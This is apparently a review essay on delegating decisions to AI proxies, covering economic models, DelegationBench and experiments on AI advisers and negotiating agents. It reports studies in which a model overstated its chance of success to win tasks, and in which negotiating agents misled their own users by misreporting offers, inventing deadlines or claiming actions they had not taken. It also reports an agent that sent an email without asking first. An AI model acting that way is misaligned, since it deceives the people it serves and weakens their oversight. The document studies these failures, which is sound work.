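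If the manager gives up formal authority, the AI's choice goes ahead whenever the AI is informed, and the value falls slightly, to 50. Aghion and Tirole still see a case for delegating, because people work harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them. If delegation raised the agent's chance of being informed from 80 per cent to 90, the value would be 55. This argument applies poorly to AI, because how thoroughly a program searches depends mainly on its design and on how much computing its user pays for. Without the extra effort, the manager should keep the right to decide and expect that right to matter in about one case in ten.

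That share shrinks as the number of proposals grows. Aghion and Tirole describe an overloaded principal who has no time to learn about each activity and endorses many poor projects. Urgency has the same effect. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies their distinction to companies that buy AI systems to support decisions. Park adds that a system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

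### Private knowledge and unknown bias

The bicycle model assumes that the AI knows everything the buyer knows and more. Suppose instead that the right amount also depends on how steep the ride to work is, which only the buyer knows. A buyer who keeps the decision can hear the AI's "low" or "high" and then adjust for steepness, so the loss from advice remains 0.031. A proxy that lacks this information cannot adjust, so the loss from delegation rises from 0.01 to 0.01 plus the variance of the adjustment. Delegation becomes worse than advice once that variance exceeds 0.021, which corresponds to a typical adjustment of about 144. The buyer can avoid the extra loss by telling the proxy how steep the ride is, but only if they think to mention it.

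The model also assumes that the buyer knows the AI's bias. If the buyer is unsure, the expected loss from full delegation is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. An average bias of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is worse than ignoring the AI and spending 1,500. So an AI that is only slightly biased on average may still be a bad proxy if nobody can predict the direction of its bias in a given case.

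Park argues that this is the usual position of companies that buy AI systems. They can change the prompts and the workflow, but the vendor's training limits how far the system's recommendations can move, and the vendor can change those limits later. Park tested an open-weight Llama model from Meta on 20 business decisions, each with two options, before and after alignment training, in which the vendor adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Some of that rigidity is deliberate and useful, as when a model won't recommend hiding a safety defect, but buyers can't easily tell beforehand which recommendations are fixed.

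*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a principal who designs an algorithm whose prediction everyone can see. The principal then either acts on the prediction or delegates the decision to a human agent who has private information and somewhat different aims. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The highest scores automatically trigger an investigation, and a social worker decides the remaining cases. Xu proves that delegating a yes-or-no decision strictly benefits the principal only if the agent's information could change the decision and the principal would always make the same choice as the agent if given the same information.

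The result does not depend on which side is the machine. Suppose a used bicycle is worth a gain of 20 to the buyer if it is sound and a loss of 20 if it is not. The buyer should then buy only if the chance that it is sound is above 50 per cent. The AI earns a commission, and its own threshold is 30 per cent. At present both put the chance at 25 per cent, so neither would buy. What happens if the buyer delegates depends on how much more the AI can find out:

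- If a quick look at the photographs moves the chance to 22 or 28 per cent, the AI never buys, and delegating makes no difference.
- If a better check moves it to 10 or 40 per cent, equally often, the AI buys at 40 per cent when the buyer would not have. The buyer loses 4 each time, or 2 on average.
- If a full inspection moves it to 10 per cent in three cases out of four and to 70 per cent in the fourth, the AI buys only when the buyer would have agreed. The buyer gains 8 in that fourth case, or 2 on average.

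A better-informed AI can therefore be a worse proxy, up to a point. A buyer who can decline to delegate is safe from this. A rule that always gives the decision to the same party removes that protection, and Xu uses this to argue against laws that require a human in the loop in every case. If the human's aims differ enough, the result can be worse than letting the algorithm decide alone.

### When the AI reports its own chances

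People often decide whether to delegate by asking the AI how likely it is to succeed. If the AI gains from getting the task, its answer is again advice from an interested party. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation. A user can do a task alone, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay the AI a fee of 0.1 to do it, in which case it may fail. Success is worth 1, so doing the task alone yields 0.5 and delegating yields the AI's chance of success minus 0.1. The user should therefore delegate if that chance is above 0.6. The AI's chance of success is 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. Only the AI knows whether the task is easy or hard, and it reports either a high or a low chance. Some AIs always report honestly and others maximise their fees over two rounds, and the user cannot tell them apart.

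Honest reporting by every AI can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed that all reports were honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15 per cent of the time. The AI would lose nothing by bluffing, so a fee-maximising AI would bluff. An AI may also understate its chances, because the user finds out how good it is only by delegating, and an AI that the user turns down can't fail. Understating benefits the AI only if the user believes that honest AIs are in the minority.

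Arghal and colleagues put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the AI's role and gave it the true chance of success for each task. It reported a high chance for 98 per cent of the easy tasks and 56 per cent of the hard ones, which is less bluffing than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72 per cent of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and forgive a failure.

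These rates make the reports useless for some users. If half of all tasks are easy, an AI with these rates succeeds on only 59.6 per cent of the tasks for which it reports a high chance of success, just under the 60 per cent at which delegating breaks even. A user who knew this would do every task alone. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, across all the situations they tested, a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68 per cent of the gain from delegating to an honest AI. Of that loss, 71 per cent comes from information missing from the reports, so being more sceptical does not recover it. Users also differ in how sceptical they are. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) includes this variation in a model of financial advisers and their clients.

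The 56 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often AI products exaggerate in practice, because the prompt described the model as "strategic", with a payoff that came only from delegation, and the user was a formula. But the effect also appeared when the model judged real mathematics questions itself. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points in it. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which a user needs to see, was half as large in the game.

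### When to ask first

An AI that consults its user as it goes needs a rule for when to interrupt. A simple one is to ask when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of interrupting:

ask if *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose answering a question takes the user ten seconds and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of picking a file the user wanted to keep. If the AI moves the file to the trash, a mistake takes a minute to undo, so the expected loss is three seconds, which is too little to justify a ten-second question. If the AI deletes the file permanently and replacing it would take two hours, the expected loss is six minutes, and it should ask. Eric Horvitz derived thresholds of this type in the 1990s for programs that share control with their users.

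The rule assumes that the answer will be right. If a user who gets fifty questions a day clicks "yes" to all of them, each question takes ten seconds and does not reduce the chance of error. So *p* should be the amount by which asking reduces the chance of error. Who estimates *p* also matters. An AI that puts its chance of error at 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent expects to lose only seven seconds by deleting the file permanently, so it does not ask.

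*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how far current models draw such distinctions. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. Stakes and reversibility are both part of *L* in the rule above, so a model that followed the rule would act less often when the stakes were higher or the action could not be undone.

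Most of the ten models responded to these features, but unevenly. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The user's request had the largest effect, with every model acting at least 78 points less often when the user had not asked for the action. Among three computer science students who labelled the scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 per cent.

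Thirteen of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility also changed something else. When those pairs are removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes falls from 42 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's rises to 100.

The models' agreement with the students ranged from 51 to 73 per cent, but agreement is a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looks only for certain words and phrases, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, even though its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model but did not respond to higher stakes in any of the 12 pairs that tested them. The students also often disagreed with one another, so their majority view is only a rough guide to when a model should ask.

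The models also had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways (the test with tools never mentioned permission, for example). But anyone who chooses a proxy based on its answers to hypothetical questions may overestimate how often it will check with them.

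Approval did not always lead to action, either. When a model stopped to ask, it received a standard reply of "yes, go ahead". Models then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where they had simply asked for permission, but in only a third of the cases where they had asked about timing, because the reply didn't include a time.

Models did far better with written rules. When given a policy that determined the right decision, three models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 per cent of the time. With policies in ordinary language, they made six errors, all of them unnecessary questions. A user who can say in advance which actions need permission should therefore write that down rather than rely on the model to judge what is risky.

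## Experiments that compare advice, approval and full delegation

In the previous section's models, people make the best possible use of advice. Real people may edit or ignore good advice, so delegating could work better than taking advice even if the AI had no bias. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared the arrangements by giving 243 people the same AI model as an adviser, a coach and a delegate.

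### Trading chips with three kinds of help

The participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, in a game from Qian, Zhu and colleagues' *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026). Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For each player, a computer draws private values for the other colours at random between 10 cents and 1 dollar. Players take turns making offers, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and each makes three offers in a game. The other two players answer privately, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. Everyone can see how many chips the others hold and what they have offered. Players earn a larger cash bonus the more their chips gain in value.

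A two-colour version of the game shows why the size of a trade matters. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ana gives Ben ten blue chips for ten green ones, she gains 3 dollars and he gains 4. If they cautiously swap three for three, they gain only 2.10 dollars in total and still use one of the game's nine offers.

Qian and colleagues score a group by dividing its total gain by the largest possible one. That maximum is what a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve by moving chips freely, as long as nobody ended up worse off than at the start. Here the planner would give Ben all ten of Ana's blue chips for four green ones, and five of Carla's blue chips for six green ones, for a total gain of 8.50. The swap of ten for ten therefore scores 7/8.50, or 0.82, and the swap of three for three scores 0.25. The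 score does not depend on how the players divide the gain, and in the planner's solution all 8.50 goes to Ben.

Human groups without AI scored 0.537 on average in the earlier experiment, partly because people like to swap equal numbers of chips. When Zhu and colleagues had their AI play all three seats in simulations, the groups scored 0.595.

The three forms of help correspond to points on the older scales of automation. The Advisor recommended an offer or an answer, which the player could submit, edit or discard. The Coach commented on a draft the player had written. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with nearly the same prompt. Players could choose to play any turn without the AI. Each group played three games, one with each form of help, in random order. Players could not tell whether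 the others were using AI, and they could not learn from the instructions that the AI traded better than people.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group score from 0.537 | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Share of offers made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Accepted offers made with the AI | 158 | 157 | 160 |
| Average joint surplus of these | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
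| Accepted offers made by hand | 157 | 200 | 186 |
| Average joint surplus of these | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI. Many who preferred the Advisor said it helped them while leaving them in control. Yet only access to the Delegate raised the groups' joint surplus significantly, by about 16 per cent.

If the Delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. But Zhu and colleagues tested three forms of help, which makes a chance finding more likely, and after they correct for this the figure is 10 in 100. That is above the usual threshold for significance of 5 in 100, so the result is only suggestive. They also report a gain of 0.028 per player, but this is the group's gain of 0.084 divided by three, so it adds no separate evidence.

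The baseline is another weakness. Randomisation makes the three forms of help comparable, but the games without AI come from an earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, with different participants. The baseline includes all 216 of those participants, two thirds of whom played easier versions with two or three colours. Qian and colleagues also paid a base fee of 4 dollars, while Zhu and colleagues paid 10.

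### Did people spoil the AI's offers?

Zhu and colleagues argue that people act as a "human filter" by editing or ignoring good proposals, and that the Delegate leads because its users can't do this. Their evidence is strongest for the Coach, where only 30.5 per cent of users changed their offer after reading its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, people stuck to their first answer 96 per cent of the time.

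People deferred more to the Advisor. Those who asked it for an offer submitted 71 per cent of its suggestions unchanged. When they edited a suggestion, they made the trade smaller more often than larger, but by only about half a chip on average, in trades of around twelve chips.

The numbers in the table don't fit the filter account well for the Advisor. Players used the AI for more of their offers in Advisor games than in Delegate games, and even after editing, the accepted ones were almost as good as those in Delegate games. Nearly 90 per cent of the Delegate's lead comes from offers in which the AI had no part. Offers that people wrote by hand created about 420 dollars in all the Advisor games together and 578 in the Delegate games, while offers made with the AI created about 506 and 526. These totals are the number of accepted offers multiplied by their average surplus.

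Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bold offers improved everyone's trading, but the Advisor games had just as many good AI offers, and the hand-written offers there remained poor. Time pressure may have contributed. Players had a minute for each offer, and waiting about ten seconds for the AI's advice left them less time to think. Players who delegated had nothing more to do. The result could also be partly chance, since the Delegate groups averaged 0.62, slightly more than the 0.595 of groups made up entirely of the AI, even though people still wrote half of the offers.

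The same doubt applies to the paper's most encouraging finding, that counterparties who did not use the AI earned 21.6 per cent more in Delegate games than players in the baseline. If the Delegate had exploited them, they would have earned less. But the difference narrowly misses significance before correction (p = 0.054) and is well short of it afterwards (p = 0.16). These players also chose not to use the AI, perhaps because they were already good at the game. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that players who did not use the Advisor earned slightly less than the baseline.

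If the 21.6 per cent is real, it undermines another of Zhu and colleagues' estimates, a gain of 0.043 adjusted for people who didn't use the Delegate. They divided the average gain of 0.028 by the share of players who used the Delegate for at least one offer, about 65 per cent. That calculation is valid only if access to the Delegate made no difference to non-users, but non-users in Delegate games scored higher than users, at 0.218 against 0.201.

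### Delegating but staying in touch

A person can also delegate and remain available for questions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested how much the user's presence matters with a framework called PRESENT. They had two copies of the same language model bargain on behalf of two users. They ran each combination of seven games and eight models 100 times with neither user present and 100 times with one user present, for a total of 11,200 negotiations.

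In the version without a simulated user, each agent receives a full description of its user's preferences and then acts alone. In the other version, another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates the user on one side. This user talks privately with the agent before the bargaining starts, answers questions during it, and must consent to the final deal. The user never writes to the other side, so the agent remains a proxy.

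The side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average, but the gain varied greatly between games:

| Game | Joint surplus from a deal | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an unnamed good | always 50 | +35.8% |
| Division of 100 dollars | always 100 | +25.9% |
| Hourly rate for an engineer | always 5 | +19.2% |
| Price of a bicycle | always 100 | +12.4% |
| Price of a used car | always 15,000 | +1.4% |
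| Division of camping supplies | varies | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Division of books, hats and balls | varies | −0.7% (not significant) |

These percentages are relative to the highest average payoff in the game. For example, if a side's payoff rises from 25 to 39 of the 50 at stake, the gain of 14 counts as 36 per cent, because 14 is 36 per cent of 39.

The agents with users bargained harder than agents acting alone. They made more offers, 5.0 on average compared with 2.9, and smaller concessions. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17 per cent of negotiations compared with 3 per cent. In one case, the user described a figure as a strong target and not a minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". This tactic was almost unrelated to how well the agent did.

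Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the user's guidance from that of the user's presence by substituting a user who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain disappeared. When the user gave real guidance in the opening conversation and only stock answers afterwards, the gain was 7.0 per cent, about half of the full amount. This proportion may vary, since in a smaller set of models and games the opening conversation alone produced a gain of 18.6 per cent out of a possible 24.0.

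### A larger total or a larger share

Zhu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that groups do better when people don't intervene, while Pan and colleagues found that human intervention helps agents do better. In the haggle over the used bicycle, where the joint surplus was 40, Zhu and colleagues would look at whether the two sides enlarge that surplus, for instance by adding delivery to the deal. Pan and colleagues would look at whether the buyer pays 70 instead of 80.

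All the significant gains in PRESENT come from the five games in which a deal always has the same total value, so whatever one side gains in a completed deal, the other loses. In the other two games, both sides can gain by finding out who wants what, as in the chip game, and there the user added no measurable gain. So the 13.7 per cent is mostly a larger share for one side. If both sides had users, they couldn't both gain this way, and two tougher agents might fail to agree.

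The users also differ, since Zhu and colleagues studied people, who tended towards small and equal trades, while the users in PRESENT are language models that give detailed strategic advice. In one published transcript of a negotiation over food, water and firewood, the user tells its agent to open with a strong offer, concede water first and keep its exact priorities private. Such a user and its agent are in effect a team of two negotiators. The gain also depends on which model plays the user. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.6 Terra, the gain fell from 25 to 11 per cent in the division of 100 dollars but rose from 15 to 20 per cent in the bicycle game. A human user who likes equal splits might produce no gain.

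The agents without users in PRESENT were given the user's full preferences, including a formula for the payoff, which few real proxies have. A real buyer's one-line message may not mention a buckled wheel, so a proxy also benefits from being able to ask about it. PRESENT doesn't measure this benefit. Agents that had both the full preferences and a user earned about as much as agents that had to ask, so the gain came from the user's guidance on how to bargain. For real users with incomplete instructions, the figure of 13.7 per cent could therefore be too low as well as too high.

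### Misleading the other side and the user

Having a user also made the agents less truthful. Pan and colleagues used a language model to search the transcripts for statements that contradicted the record, false urgency, and promises about things outside the negotiation. The share of agents that misled the other side in one of these ways rose from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent. Negotiations with a user are longer and so give agents more opportunities to mislead, but this explains only about a third of the increase.

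In 14.3 per cent of negotiations, the agent misled its own user. Usually it misreported what the other side had offered or left out an important alternative. Sometimes it claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a deadline. One agent told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The other version has no comparable figure because its agents have no users to mislead.

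The models also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 per cent. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9 per cent. Small differences between models may not mean much, because Pan and colleagues validated the judging model on only 20 negotiations, which one of them had labelled by hand. It agreed with those labels fairly well.

Misleading statements had practically no correlation with payoff, so a user who looked only at the price would see no sign of a problem. The agents misled people even without bad guidance. When the user gave only stock answers, the agents misled the user in 8.6 per cent of negotiations and the other side in 3.7 per cent.

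### Approving the last step

Requiring the user to consent to the deal is a form of approval, and Pan and colleagues removed this requirement in a test on their smaller set of models and games. The gain in payoff hardly changed, going from 24.0 per cent with consent to 22.5 per cent without it. But the share of negotiations in which agents misled their users fell from 13.4 per cent to 4.3 per cent, since asking for consent is one of the main times an agent describes a deal to its user. Letting the user read the whole conversation between the agents did not reduce how often agents misled their users.

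Two of the published transcripts suggest which errors approval can catch. In the first, an agent told its user that the other side had offered both hats and the ball, when it had offered only the hats. The request for consent listed the exact terms, and the user refused. In the second, a user who was dividing 100 dollars told its agent to offer 42 and to accept the other side's demand of 43 only if the other side would not change it. The agent accepted 43 at once, then told the user that the other side had held firm, and the user consented. The terms were correct, but they did not show that the agent had never offered 42.

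People most want an agent to ask for approval when its action reaches somebody else. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks: finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. All 20 mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

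Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", where the user has no complaint about the result but would not have authorised the action. The email is an imperfect example, because the students also rated it the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the regret may have been about the email itself. High stakes may still matter to people despite the low ratings for checking the assignment. OpenClaw only identified the file to submit, so the students had no submission to approve.

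Zhu and colleagues propose that the Delegate in their game show the user its offer and send it after 5 to 30 seconds unless the user objects. They haven't tested this compromise. It would probably satisfy some of the players who wanted to stay in control, but anyone who feels obliged to check every offer would save little effort by delegating.

### Doing it yourself or handing it over

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide work with an agent when there is no counterparty to bargain with. The researchers gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts, such as creating a post or finding and deleting a user. One group of 23 used only the ordinary menus and forms. A second group of 25 could also ask an AI assistant to do any operation for them. A third group of 25 had the same choice but was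 told to use the assistant as much as possible.

| Average per task | Menus only | Free choice | Told to prefer the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |
| Clicks | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Pages opened | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The assistant saved more clicks than chance would explain, but the differences in time were well within what chance would produce. The time recorded for students who delegated included phrasing the request, waiting for the assistant and looking at the result. The students were young and used to computers, so people who find menus difficult might save more.

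Dizon and colleagues expected students to delegate harmless operations more readily than destructive ones, but found no significant relation between the type of operation and the number of messages to the assistant. Students sent an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting something, about the same as when looking something up, and 0.25 when updating. This seems to conflict with their reaction to the email, but the deletions were in a practice application, whereas the email was addressed to a professor. The application also opened the relevant page after each successful request, so students could see what had changed.

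Differences between students mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, even after Dizon and colleagues allowed for the instructions each group had received. Even in the group that was supposed to prefer the assistant, some students hardly used it. The experiment can't show why, because nobody asked the students how much they trusted the assistant. Counting messages is also a crude measure of delegation. A student who writes "delete this account, but show me the name first" keeps more control than one who writes "delete it", but both count as one message.

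## Games between proxies: failures of control and failures of cooperation

In most of these experiments, at least one person could still step in. If every principal delegates completely, the result depends on the proxies alone. A proxy may then pursue something its principal doesn't want. Even if each proxy does exactly what its principal wants, together they may leave all the principals worse off than necessary. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls the first a control problem and the second a cooperation problem, and offers a model for measuring both.

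Their delegation game pairs each principal with one proxy. It has three parts:

*D* = (*S*, *u*, *û*)

*S* contains every combination of strategies the proxies could choose. For each combination, *u* gives the proxies' utilities and *û* gives the principals'. The proxies act on *u*, but whether the arrangement succeeds depends on *û*. A proxy's utility only summarises which outcomes its choices favour, and doesn't imply that a program feels anything.

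### Two cars and two routes

Their example has two self-driving cars, each carrying a passenger. Call the passengers Dana and Eli. Each car can take route A, the motorway, or route B, along the beachfront. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2. If both cars choose the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on A or 2 on B. The table gives the utility of Dana's car first:

| | Eli's car takes A | Eli's car takes B |
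|---|---|---|
| Dana's car takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Dana's car takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that each car has the same preferences as its passenger. Route A is then better for Dana's car whatever Eli's car does, since it yields 3 instead of 2 if Eli's car takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if Eli's car takes B. The same is true for Eli's car, so both take A. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the average utility is 3. If the cars took different routes, the average would be 4. Two commuters who met every morning could each average 4 by taking turns on route A. Because each car acts on its passenger's preferences, the loss of 1 is purely a failure of cooperation.

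Now suppose Dana likes the sea and dislikes traffic. She values sharing the motorway at 2, having it to herself at 3, sharing the beachfront at 3, and having it to herself at 4. Her car still has its old objective, and the objective of Eli's car still matches his preferences. Both cars take the motorway again, so Dana gets 2 and Eli gets 3, an average of 2.5. A car that shared Dana's preferences would have taken the beachfront, leaving the motorway to Eli. Dana would have got 4 and Eli 6, an average of 5, without any agreement between the cars. The average is 2.5 lower entirely because Dana's car has the wrong objective.

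Better cooperation between the cars might not help Dana and Eli. The cars' average is 4 whichever of them takes the motorway, so the cars have no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. But the passengers average 5 if Dana's car goes by the beach and 2.5 if Eli's does.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (whether preferences agree) and capability (how well the proxies pursue them).

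**Individual alignment** compares a proxy with its principal. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten, or adding a constant, doesn't change their preferences, so the raw numbers have to be put on a common scale first. In their worked example, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest utility and divide by the largest figure that remains, ignoring its sign. For the four outcomes (both on A, only Dana's car on A, only Eli's car on A, both on B), this gives:

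| | Original utilities | On the common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's car | 3, 6, 2, 0 | 0, 1, −1/3, −1 |
| Dana | 2, 3, 4, 3 | −1, 0, 1, 0 |

The distance between the two is the largest gap, which is 4/3 and occurs when only Eli's car takes the motorway. Then

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance

which is 1/3 for Dana and her car. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0. The score depends on how one measures distance. With the ordinary straight-line distance that Sourbut and colleagues use in their simulations, Dana's car scores 0.24. Two completely unrelated sets of preferences would score about 0.29, so on that scale a proxy that scores 0.3 hardly agrees with its principal at all.

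**Individual capability** is the share of the attainable utility that a proxy secures, given what the others do:

individual capability = (utility obtained − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

If Eli's car takes the motorway, Dana's car can get 3 by joining it or 2 by going elsewhere. If Dana's car makes the better choice 70 per cent of the time, it averages 2.7 and has a capability of 0.7. Capability here measures how well the car pursues its own objective, whether or not Dana agrees with that objective.

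**Collective alignment** compares the proxies with one another. It combines their rescaled utilities into a single set for the group, measures each proxy's distance from that set, and subtracts the average distance from 1, giving more weight to proxies with more at stake. Each of the two cars is 2/3 from the group's set, so their collective alignment is 1/3. They agree that sharing the beachfront is worst but disagree about who should have the motorway.

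**Collective capability** is the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the proxies can be relied on to secure. Let *w*\* be the highest average utility the proxies could reach, *w*₀ their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *w*ₑ the lowest average consistent with their individual mistakes. Proxies with a collective capability of *CC* reach at least

*w*ₑ + *CC* × (*w*\* − *w*₀)

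For two cars that make no mistakes, *w*ₑ and *w*₀ are both 3 and *w*\* is 4. Their collective capability is 0 if they may share the motorway, 0.5 if they are guaranteed an average of 3.5, and 1 if they always split up. They might split up by following a traffic rule, making an agreement or using a shared coin toss, and the method doesn't affect the score.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can change while the other three stay the same, so the result can be very bad even when some of the scores are high. In the Traveller's Dilemma, for example, a standard puzzle in game theory, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 dollars for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays each of them the lower claim, but adds 2 dollars for the traveller who made it and deducts 2 dollars from the other. Their payments never differ by more than 4 dollars, so their interests nearly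 coincide. But each does best by claiming one dollar less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Using a family of such games, Sourbut and colleagues show that proxies with perfect control and almost perfect collective alignment can still lose nearly everything.

### The bound on what the principals lose

Their main result, Theorem 1, limits how far the principals' average utility can fall short of the best attainable:

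loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − *IA*ᵢ) + *r*\* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

The first term is the loss from misalignment. *IA*ᵢ is the individual alignment of proxy *i*, *n* is the number of principals, and *m̂*ᵢ is the size of principal *i*'s stakes, the number that the rescaling divided their utilities by. The constant *K* depends on the measure of distance and is 1 here. The 4 arises because alignment is defined with a factor of ½, and because misalignment can both make the actual outcome look better than it is and make the best outcome look worse.

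The square brackets contain the proxies' own losses. The term *w*₀ − *w*ₑ is the loss from individual mistakes, and (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀) is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor *r*\* converts the proxies' utility into the principals'. For each principal and proxy, the conversion rate *r*ᵢ is the principal's stakes divided by the proxy's, and *r*\* can be any value between the lowest and highest of these rates. The remainder, *R*, corrects for using one rate for every pair. It can be made zero if all the rates are equal or if all the proxies have the same preferences.

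When the cars' objectives match their passengers', the alignment term and the remainder are zero. The cars make no mistakes and don't cooperate, so the bound is 1 × [0 + 1 × 1] = 1, which equals the actual loss.

When Dana prefers the beach, her stakes are 1 because her utilities lie within 1 of their midpoint. The alignment term is therefore 4/2 × 1 × 2/3 = 1.33. The conversion rate is 1/3 for Dana and 1 for Eli. With *r*\* set to 1, the cooperation term is 1 and the remainder is 0.33. The bound is then 2.67, and the actual loss is 2.5.

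The terms are not shares of the blame, because giving Dana's car the right objective would eliminate the whole loss, including the cooperation term. The cars would then be playing a different game, whose equilibrium is also the best outcome. The division is also partly arbitrary. If *r*\* is set to 1/3, the cooperation term falls to 0.33 and the remainder rises to 1, with the same total.

The harm from mistakes depends heavily on the game. If both cars choose at random, which gives each a capability of 0.5, their average falls from 3 to 2.75. At a capability of 0.7 they lose nothing, because a car that takes the beachfront by mistake relieves the congestion. But Sourbut and colleagues also construct games where perfectly rational proxies would reach the ideal result, while even tiny errors can bring the result close to the worst one.

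Collective alignment affects the bound only through the remainder, but it also limits how good the best outcome can be. Ideally each car would have the motorway to itself and get 6, which is impossible. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between this ideal and the best attainable average is at most *K*/*n* times the sum of the proxies' stakes times (1 − collective alignment). For the cars this is 6/2 × 2/3 = 2, which is exactly the gap between 6 and 4, the best average they can get however they play.

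### Whose stakes count

In a later essay, *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, Sourbut (2024) recalls that the team expected perfectly aligned and perfectly cooperative proxies to produce the best result for their principals. The team could prove only that the result would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one principal better off without making another worse off.

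Suppose both passengers again have the same preferences as their cars, but Dana is on her way to hospital and every outcome matters ten times as much to her. This doesn't change which outcomes she prefers, so alignment is still perfect. The cars also cooperate perfectly and take different routes. If Dana's car gets the motorway, the passengers get 60 and 2, an average of 31. If Eli's gets it, they get 20 and 6, an average of 13. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and the cars have no reason to choose the one with the higher average. If Eli's car gets the motorway, the loss is 18, all of which falls in the bound's remainder *R*.

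The missing condition is calibration, which requires the proxies' stakes to be in the same proportions as the principals'. Sourbut compares this to two groups of hunters who agree to hunt a mammoth together. One group might get a single steak or most of the animal, and either deal could be better for both groups than gathering fruit, so agreeing to cooperate doesn't determine how much weight each group should get.

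Calibration is harder than it looks from the formula because it requires comparing Dana's utility with Eli's, and their choices of route don't reveal how the two compare. If the cars asked passengers how urgent their trips were, every passenger would have a reason to claim an emergency.

### Simulations and estimates

Sourbut and colleagues checked the theory on randomly generated games. They held three of the measures at 0.9, varied the fourth from 0 to 1, and at each step generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. On average, the principals did better as any measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. In further tests with up to about 1,000 outcomes, the relationships held, but the bound became looser as the games grew or the other measures fell.

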